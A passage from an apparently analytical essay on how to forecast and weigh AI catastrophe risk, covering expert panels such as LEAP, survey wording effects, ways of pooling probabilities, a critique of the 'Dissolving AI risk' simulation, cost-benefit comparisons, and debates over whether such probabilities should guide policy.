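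Karger and colleagues propose two substitutes. One is a set of early indicators, events that should happen within a few years if the long-term outcome is going to happen. In 2015 experts chose three for a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. They looked for indicators that were closely related to the scenario but not to each other, so that each would add information. Forecasters can be scored on such questions quickly, but the scores are useful only if the indicators do predict the later event. Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to check this, and they turn to conditional trees to help choose better questions.

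The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. Organisers can then score the teams within days, even on a question such as the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years.

Scoring teams on how well they predict each other's answers is meant to reward careful thought rather than following the crowd. If the teams cannot talk to each other and neither knows what the other already believes, the best way to predict a careful team's answer should be to think carefully about the question. In earlier experiments by Karger and others, people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate about real events as people who predicted the events directly. Karger and colleagues therefore proposed asking forecasters to predict both the outcome and other people's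 forecasts for every long-term question. They expected the predictions about other people to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, because forecasters who will be scored soon have more reason to be careful, but they had not yet tested this.

If both teams share a misconception, both will score well under reciprocal scoring, a weakness its inventors acknowledge. The method also doesn't reward someone for noticing something that the other team will miss. If Karl had to predict the answer of people like Ruth, he would say about 3%, but he would still believe 0.95%. Researchers therefore need to keep a person's prediction of other people's views separate from that person's own view.

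A probability without an explanation is also of little use to a policymaker, however well it scores. Karger and colleagues suggest scoring explanations as well, by how much they improve the forecasts of the people who read them. If a reader moves from 20% to 35% after reading an argument, and the event then happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.42 and the argument's author gets credit for the 0.22. If the event does not happen, the author loses 0.08. A persuasive but wrong argument therefore lowers its author's score, though this method, too, needs questions that somebody can eventually settle.

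### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, puts several of these ideas into practice. The institute planned to survey the panel every month for at least three years, repeating some questions annually. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

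Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. When no official data will be available to settle a question, the institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the relevant date.

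People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties. Only 8% of the respondents worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. The adjustment cannot correct for differences that the institute did not record, such as how worried people were before they were invited.

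For quantities such as the share of work done with AI, panellists usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule treats errors in each number differently. For the 25% figure, it penalises a guess that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which gives panellists a reason to choose a figure that the true value will probably exceed.

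With these answers, Murphy and colleagues could separate two things that a single median hides. They fitted a full distribution to each expert's three numbers and then combined the distributions. The variance of the combined distribution, a measure of its spread, has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's distribution + variance between the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average variance within experts is 25 and the variance between them is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total variance. If each standard deviation were 10 points, disagreement would account for half.

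LEAP found that, across all the questions where experts could express a range, uncertainty within each expert accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. One question was what share of US work hours people would spend using generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18%, a quarter said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. The typical expert's own range was almost as wide, with a one-in-four chance of 9% or less and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%.

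This limits what a search for cruxes can achieve. Even if the experts resolved every disagreement and settled on the same central estimate, about half of the variance would remain, because each of them is unsure. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar answers as groups, so profession explained little of the disagreement. The exact split between disagreement and individual uncertainty is itself uncertain, because the experts gave no numbers below their 25% figure or above their 75% figure. The extremes, which matter most for catastrophes, therefore come from fitted curves.

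LEAP's 2026 survey on major risks asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress, which helps distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about what it will do. For example, two experts might both accept the panel's medians for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, which were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an expert who gave rapid progress an 80% chance would put the overall risk at 8.4%, and one who gave it a 20% chance would put it at 3.6%. From the overall figures alone, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they actually disagree about how fast it will advance.

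### How wording can mislead

An early LEAP question about the speed of AI progress shows how easily a survey can go wrong. The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it could handle almost all of those that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no human freelancer could outperform it, and AI researchers could finish years of work in weeks or months. The question then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

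The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's November 2025 report presented as the chance of rapid progress. Critics on an online forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

An expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose it anyway if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, these shares average 26%. Another expert might give the same answer because she is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these answers by their squared error, so the first expert should answer 26%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would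 be 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said later that he had misread the question.

Within weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, saying that they could not score direct forecasts of which scenario will come true because there would be no agreed answer in 2030. They also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. Both points are fair, but the correction could not recover what the respondents had meant. One critic suggested asking for each person's own probability as well as a prediction about the panel, much as Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for long-term questions.

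Another complaint was that panellists could not answer "none of these" when asked about the scenarios. One critic thought that even the slow scenario, in which robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, assumed a great deal of progress. According to one of the report's researchers, other people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The institute had dropped a different question, about AI tutoring in schools, because panellists had understood it in opposite ways.

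The format of the answer may matter even more than the question's wording. In its 2023 report on the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute described a survey of 912 US college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance of tails in a coin toss and a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

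| | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up introduced the new format and the examples together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the effect. Seeing a percentage may lead people to think mostly of whole numbers from 1 to 99, and reading about lightning may lead them to consider much smaller risks. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, and many experts already had firm views. But the institute had not tested this, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

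Some evidence points the other way. In a survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Its *FAQ* explains that respondents were randomly assigned different versions of this question, including one limited to the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each of the three versions was 5% or 10%. This suggests that the researchers' answers do not depend on small changes in wording, though it does not show what they would have said if asked for "1 in X".

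Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". One remedy Karger and colleagues propose is to divide an unlikely event into steps, so that forecasters can work with more familiar numbers. Someone who thinks extinction requires four steps, each with a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 1 in 10,000. But errors also multiply. If the right figure for each step was 20%, the answer should have been 1 in 625, sixteen times higher.

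## The case for weighing costs and benefits as distributions

A forecaster who splits extinction into four steps and gives each one a 10% chance probably does not believe that 10% is exactly right. Suppose she thinks each figure is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If the four errors are independent, the average chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the same as if every figure were exactly 10%. But the errors may share a cause, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, so that the figures are either all 2% or all 18%. The chance of extinction is then either 1 in 6 million or 1 in 950, and the average is about 1 in 1,900, roughly five times the average with independent errors. Her best guess for each step is 10% in both cases, so a reader who sees only her best guesses can't tell which case applies.

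People who favour distributions want analysts to write down this kind of uncertainty for every cost and benefit and keep it in the calculation until the end.

### Drawing from ranges

The usual tool is a simulation. An analyst writes a formula for the net benefit of a choice and gives each input a range of values with probabilities. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this several thousand times with new draws. The share of runs that give a certain result is an estimate of that result's probability.

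Ruth thinks delaying for a year of testing would lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points. She considers three possible costs and three possible losses, which make nine combinations. The table gives the net benefit of delay for each.

| | Loss of $0.5 trillion (80%) | Loss of $4 trillion (15%) | Loss of $20 trillion (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs $10 billion (50%) | −$2 billion | +$54 billion | +$310 billion |
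| Delay costs $30 billion (40%) | −$22 billion | +$34 billion | +$290 billion |
| Delay costs $100 billion (10%) | −$92 billion | −$36 billion | +$220 billion |

Delay loses money in 81.5% of draws, and the median result is a loss of $2 billion. The average is still a gain of $5 billion, because the right-hand column has a 5% chance of occurring and its gains are very large. If the simulation also drew whether a catastrophe happened, delay would prevent one in only 1.6% of draws and lose money in all the others, but the average gain would still be $5 billion. House insurance has the same pattern. When outcomes are this skewed, a best guess describes the typical result but leaves out the rare large gains that raise the average.

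Ruth could calculate the average from the expected values she already had, without a simulation. When a formula only adds and multiplies independent inputs, simple arithmetic on their means gives the same average as a simulation. A simulation is worth running when the inputs are related, as in the four steps above, or when people want to know something other than the average.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example of the second kind. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when so many stars could have produced them. In a toy version, a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, each with a 10% chance, so the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. But if each of the nine figures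 is instead drawn at random from between 0% and 20%, the average is still 100 civilisations, while the galaxy is empty in about a fifth of the draws. Using only the best guesses gives the right average but understates the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

### Pooling different people's estimates

Ruth has her own ranges, but analysts of AI risk often have only single estimates from different people and must decide how to combine, or pool, them. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. An analyst could take the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, or the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and then convert the result back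 into a probability.

| Method | Pooled estimate | If the lowest expert said 0.001% | If the highest expert said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean | 3.6% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

The highest of these pooled estimates is nearly five times the lowest, though all of them are calculated from the same set of expert opinions. If the most sceptical expert became a hundred times more sceptical, the arithmetic mean would not visibly change, but both geometric means would fall by more than half. The plain geometric mean also puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3.6% and the chance of avoiding one at 78.6%, which do not add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem.

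The best way to combine experts' probabilities depends on why the experts differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

Experts may instead differ because each has seen part of the evidence. In that case, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) proved in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, a geometric pool can match the conclusion of an ideal reasoner who learns everyone's opinion. Under standard assumptions, an arithmetic pool can do so only in trivial cases. Geometric pooling has also done slightly better in practice. On 856 settled questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116 (lower is better),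 against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. But settled questions are weak evidence about how to pool estimates of extinction risk.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

The health economist Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied the method of the Fermi paper to AI and concluded that people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. Bates borrowed a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who used it to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070 and later raised the estimate to about 10%. Bates asked readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common topic to estimate the probability of each step, assuming somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as experts.

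| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
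| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six (the product)** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

The third step is there because the essay covers only AI that escapes human control, not deliberate misuse. The two groups differ mainly on the fifth step, which is whether people could stop a misbehaving system.

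The essay then accounts for the uncertainty with a simulation. In each of 5,000 rounds, a computer separately picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%.

Low results are common because a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Six draws of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of the six is 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, but if one is 100%, it rises only to 7.8%. Bates therefore thinks that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that a few very dangerous possible worlds pull the average up. The essay still takes the danger seriously. It compares 1.6% with the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, which would make most people think hard before agreeing. It recommends that funders spend more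 on finding out which kind of world this is, and prepare a separate strategy for each.

The essay won one of two $25,000 third prizes in a contest the funder Open Philanthropy held for challenges to its views on AI. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

The 1.6% figure is the weakest part of the essay. Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to average over worlds we might live in, and that the arithmetic mean of the same simulation is 9.65%. The essay's own results support him, because if one world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those worlds contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. The likelihood of a catastrophe is an average over possible worlds, unlike the question in the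 Fermi paradox of how often a galaxy would be empty, which an average could not answer.

The difference matters for spending decisions. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a catastrophe would destroy $1 trillion, and a safety measure that costs $100 billion would remove the risk entirely. The measure is worth $10 billion if the risk is 1% and $490 billion if it is 49%. That averages $250 billion, so a government should buy it. A government that used the geometric mean of the odds would put the risk at 9%, value the measure at $90 billion, and turn it down.

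The same example shows where the essay's advice is right. A government that bought the measure without knowing which world it was in would gain $150 billion on average. If it could find out first, it would buy only in the dangerous world and gain $195 billion on average. It should therefore pay up to $45 billion to find out, a figure that can't be calculated from the average risk of 25%.

The simulation did not lower the average, although it seems to have done so. It drew each answer independently, so the average of the products must equal the product of the averages, and the arithmetic means for the six steps do multiply to about 9.7%. The starting figure of 18.7% was higher only because the averages in the table are geometric means of odds, which give great weight to answers such as 99.9%.

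Drawing the answers independently is questionable. If one respondent says 20% for each of six steps and another says 90%, their overall estimates are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either respondent lowers the average to 2.8%, because most rounds then include several low answers. The survey shows a milder version of this effect. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates lists related steps among the method's main weaknesses.

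Removing the few most extreme answers to each question also raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. The claim that the risk is probably below 3% depends on whose answers are used, too. With only the self-described experts' answers, the risk was below 3% in just 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds.

It is also unclear what the simulated "worlds" are. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on luck, and another because he thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and does not know which. Only the second believes in safe and dangerous worlds that research could tell apart, but the survey recorded the same answer for both. The simulation measures how much 42 people disagreed and leaves out each person's own uncertainty, which Murphy and colleagues found to matter about as much as disagreement in LEAP.

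The structure of the chain matters most. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% to each of the six questions would get a 1.6% risk. If the chain instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, the same answers would give a 98.4% risk. Some critics of Carlsmith's model think that AI could cause a catastrophe by many separate routes, which a single chain leaves out. Bates looked for other models with probabilities attached and found only ten reviews of Carlsmith's model, so the simulation could vary the probabilities but hardly the structure.

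### Forecasts of benefits as well as harms

Every distribution so far, apart from the cost of Ruth's delay, has described harm. The case for distributions also applies to benefits, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel on both. The survey on benefits followed the one on risks within weeks, and both covered slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The figures for benefits come from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

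| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 years in 2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. Poorer countries would gain less, with growth staying close to 6%, partly because robots might bring factories back to rich countries.

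Panellists did not expect any of this to make people much happier. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 at either speed. Many panellists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the figure. For someone who values growth only because it makes people more satisfied, most of the economic benefit disappears, but the health benefits remain because people would live longer at the same level of satisfaction.

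AI might also make other disasters less likely, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, and a fair comparison would count that as a benefit. There is little sign of this benefit in the forecasts. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so if AI's share is 2 percentage points, the total is about 7%, again leaving about 5% for other causes. This comparison is rough because the medians may come from different experts.

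### A worked comparison

With a few assumptions, anyone can put the harms and benefits on one scale. The calculations below are an illustration and do not appear in either survey.

If the world has 10 billion people and a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of them, the smallest number that fits the definition, then the 8 percentage points of risk that rapid progress adds amount to 80 million expected deaths (8% of 1 billion). Rapid progress also means 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases, or about 58 million over 50 years if that gap lasts. It would therefore cause about 22 million more expected deaths than it prevents.

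This result is skewed in the same way as Ruth's. In 90% of the futures with rapid progress, no AI catastrophe occurs and the world is better off. All of the expected loss comes from the other 10%.

The result also depends on leaving out longevity. Including it requires counting years of life instead of deaths. Assume that each death, from either cause, takes away 40 years.

| Expected losses from rapid progress | Years of life |
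|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 10% of people | 3.2 billion |
| Catastrophe kills 10% (80% chance), 50% (15%) or everyone (5%) | 6.6 billion |
| Catastrophe kills everyone | 32 billion |

| Expected gains from rapid progress | Years of life |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths from the three diseases | 2.3 billion |
| The same, and 400 million Americans live ten years longer | 6.3 billion |
| The same, and all 10 billion people live ten years longer | 102 billion |

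If only Americans live longer, rapid progress is better when the catastrophe is the mildest one, but slightly worse when the catastrophe can vary in size. If everyone gains ten years, rapid progress is better even when every catastrophe means extinction. That result would change if the comparison counted the people who would never be born after an extinction. Economists' models of optimal risk also depend on whether those people are counted.

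The longevity figures are generous. Life expectancy in 2100 is calculated for someone who lives their whole life under that year's death rates, so people who are old before then would gain much less than ten years. Many panellists also expected the gains to go mainly to people with higher incomes. But an average gain of one year for 10 billion people would still add up to 10 billion years of life, about three times the expected loss from the mildest catastrophe.

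The forecasts are also medians, while a calculation of expected deaths needs means. Among the five experts in the pooling example, the mean was more than three times the median. If the LEAP experts' estimates of catastrophe have a similar spread, 80 million expected deaths could be far too low. The means for disease and longevity could be higher or lower than the medians. The sums also count both the benefits and the risk in full, although a catastrophe in 2060 would prevent many of the later benefits.

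A conditional forecast also does not estimate cause and effect. Some experts may expect rapid AI progress mainly if governments race one another and skip safety checks. The race would then cause part of the extra 8 points, and slowing AI without ending the race would not bring the risk back down to 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its scenarios only partly identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

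Finally, no government can directly choose rapid or slow progress. It can fund safety research, which might lower the risk without slowing AI, or improve clinics in poor countries, which many panellists thought would do more against the three diseases than new drugs. It can also impose a delay, as Ruth wants, but weighing a delay is very different from comparing rapid progress with slow progress. If a one-year delay puts off the benefits of rapid progress by a year, about 1.15 million more people die from the three diseases. A delay that lowered the risk of the mildest catastrophe by just 0.12 percentage points, from 10% to 9.88%, would save more lives than that. Losing gains in longevity would require a larger reduction. If 100 million people die during the year of delay and each misses ten extra years of life, the delay has to lower the risk by about 2.6 points to be worthwhile. Ruth and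 Karl assumed that a year of testing would halve the risk, but a real board would need a distribution for that figure too.

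## The case against probabilities for AI catastrophe

If the board wanted a distribution for how much a year of testing lowers the risk, someone would have to estimate the probabilities. Some critics think nobody can do this well enough to justify a government's decision. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) presents the best-known version of their case.

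They object mainly to governments using these probabilities to justify restrictions. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise, think companies may find it useful, and see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and shouldn't rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on the open release of AI models would hurt the people and companies who benefit from them, and officials would have to explain to them where a figure such as 10% came from.

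### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can appeal to past cases, to a theory or to personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the "reference class". The choice of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether humans would lose control of it.

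Some forecasters answer that people can still make useful comparisons when an event has no close precedent. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users put its chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Forecasts of unusual events can therefore be informative, but these forecasters could look at earlier Russian attacks and daily news, and they soon learned the answer. Forecasters of extinction have much less evidence to work from.

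A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must match the computing power of the human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

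That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI's dangers, agrees that there is no standard way to estimate the chance of doom. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, after months of trying to persuade one another. Most of their written reasons were informal stories about what AI might do, without a quantitative model.

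### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who judges tiny risks well, which would rule out past accuracy as a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain such an estimate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

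These totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A direct test needs far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, this result had only about a 5% chance, so there is good reason to suspect that the forecasts were too high. Testing smaller probabilities takes more questions, around 30,000 to catch someone who says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million.

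The harder problem is that those events would not resemble an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections has little to do with aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. If election forecasters shared a bias toward incumbents, a few elections would expose it, but nothing similar can correct a shared bias about extinction. They do not examine reasons why the estimates might be too low. They say the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom.

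Published estimates can also influence later ones. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who has seen the XPT's medians can use them to guess what the other team will say, so agreement may grow without any new evidence. Something similar may already have happened with language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question that AI Impacts had asked researchers about extinction or permanent loss of power. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasts, and Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written. If so, treating their answers as 241 independent opinions would count the same human guesses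 many times.

### Does every choice imply odds?

Governments have to decide even if they distrust every estimate. On Ruth and Karl's figures, delay is better if the risk is above 2.7%. If the board accepts those figures and votes for release, it is acting as though the risk is below that, even if nobody states a number.

Hickman makes a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks "by how much?" Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies compatible with a range of risk estimates, and Hickman asks "what range?" If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would raise it.

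Their partial answer is to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Better protection against ordinary cyberattacks may be worth its cost whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, and a government can judge that without a probability of doom. But this approach can't settle disputes over the most contested policies. Ruth's delay is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough, so rejecting it means betting that the risk is smaller than that.

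In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani argues that people should make decisions by proposing several options, criticising each and picking the one that best survives, rather than by multiplying probabilities and values. More important decisions should get more rounds of criticism. This is closer to how a legislature works. But if the main criticism of delay is its cost and the main criticism of release is that it might be disastrous, legislators still have to decide how seriously to take the risk of disaster.

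A choice also implies only a wide range of odds. A member could vote for release whether they put the risk at 2% or at one in a billion, and some may vote for it because they doubt that testing would work. Having to choose does not make anyone's estimate more accurate, or give officials the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET paper with the half-seen die, keeps the numbers but wants experts to give more of them. Lohn describes what the player knows about that die with three figures that add up to one: certainty that a star will come up (C = 1/6, for the known star), certainty that it will not (N = 2/6, for two known blanks), and ignorance (I = 3/6, for the unseen faces). From these he calculates:

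Belief = C = 1/6

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I = 4/6

Probability = C / (C + N) = 1/3

Belief measures the evidence for a star, and plausibility measures what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against one. The difference between them is the player's ignorance, which looking at the other three faces would remove. The probability of 1/3 is based only on the faces already seen.

For AI, C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen and N is certainty that it will not. The table applies the same formulas to four of Lohn's examples. The last two are possible readings of the 0.1% and 25% that the sceptics and the concerned group gave in 2023.

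| Example | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

Someone who hears only "25%" can't tell which row an expert means. An expert who means the first row thinks the outcome is like a spin of a wheel with a quarter of its slots marked "catastrophe". More research would not change the figure, so a policymaker may as well decide now whether protection is worth its cost. An expert who means the second row has almost no evidence either way. Research could then change the estimate a great deal, so the policymaker has a reason to fund it and to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime.

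In the last two rows, the two sides have equally little evidence for a catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn does not claim that the participants thought this, since nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one.

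Scott Alexander had already answered a similar complaint in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability doesn't describe how much evidence lies behind it and doesn't have to, because anyone who wants to know can ask. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin with an unknown bias that could favour either side. Alexander is right that the two coins are equivalent for a bet on the next toss. They differ for someone who can toss the coin a few times before betting, because only the biased coin's earlier tosses help predict the next one. A government that can fund research before it acts is in a similar position, so it needs to know how much evidence lies behind an estimate as well as the estimate itself.

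A range is a more familiar way to express uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator who estimates a 40% chance that an AI model will give inaccurate information, but is unsure of that figure, could say "between 25% and 50%". LEAP's panellists already give ranges for many quantities. Lohn agrees that a full distribution is better than a single estimate, but objects that producing one usually means assuming a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence doesn't justify.

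Lohn's own formula also makes a strong assumption, and in the row with almost total ignorance, the formula influences the answer more than anything the expert knows. The 25% in that row comes from comparing 0.001 with 0.003. If the expert moved 0.001 from N to C, the probability would rise to 50%. If the expert instead kept the original figures and split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the probability would be 49.9%.

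Belief and plausibility may also be too far apart to guide a decision. A range from 0.1% to 99.7% includes Ruth and Karl's threshold of 2.7%, so the board would vote for release if it used belief and for delay if it used plausibility. It would need a further rule to decide. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

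### When experts contradict each other

Belief and plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which has rules for combining evidence from independent sources. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result of combining their views depends first on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the rest is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32%, higher than either started with, and the plausibility is 100%.

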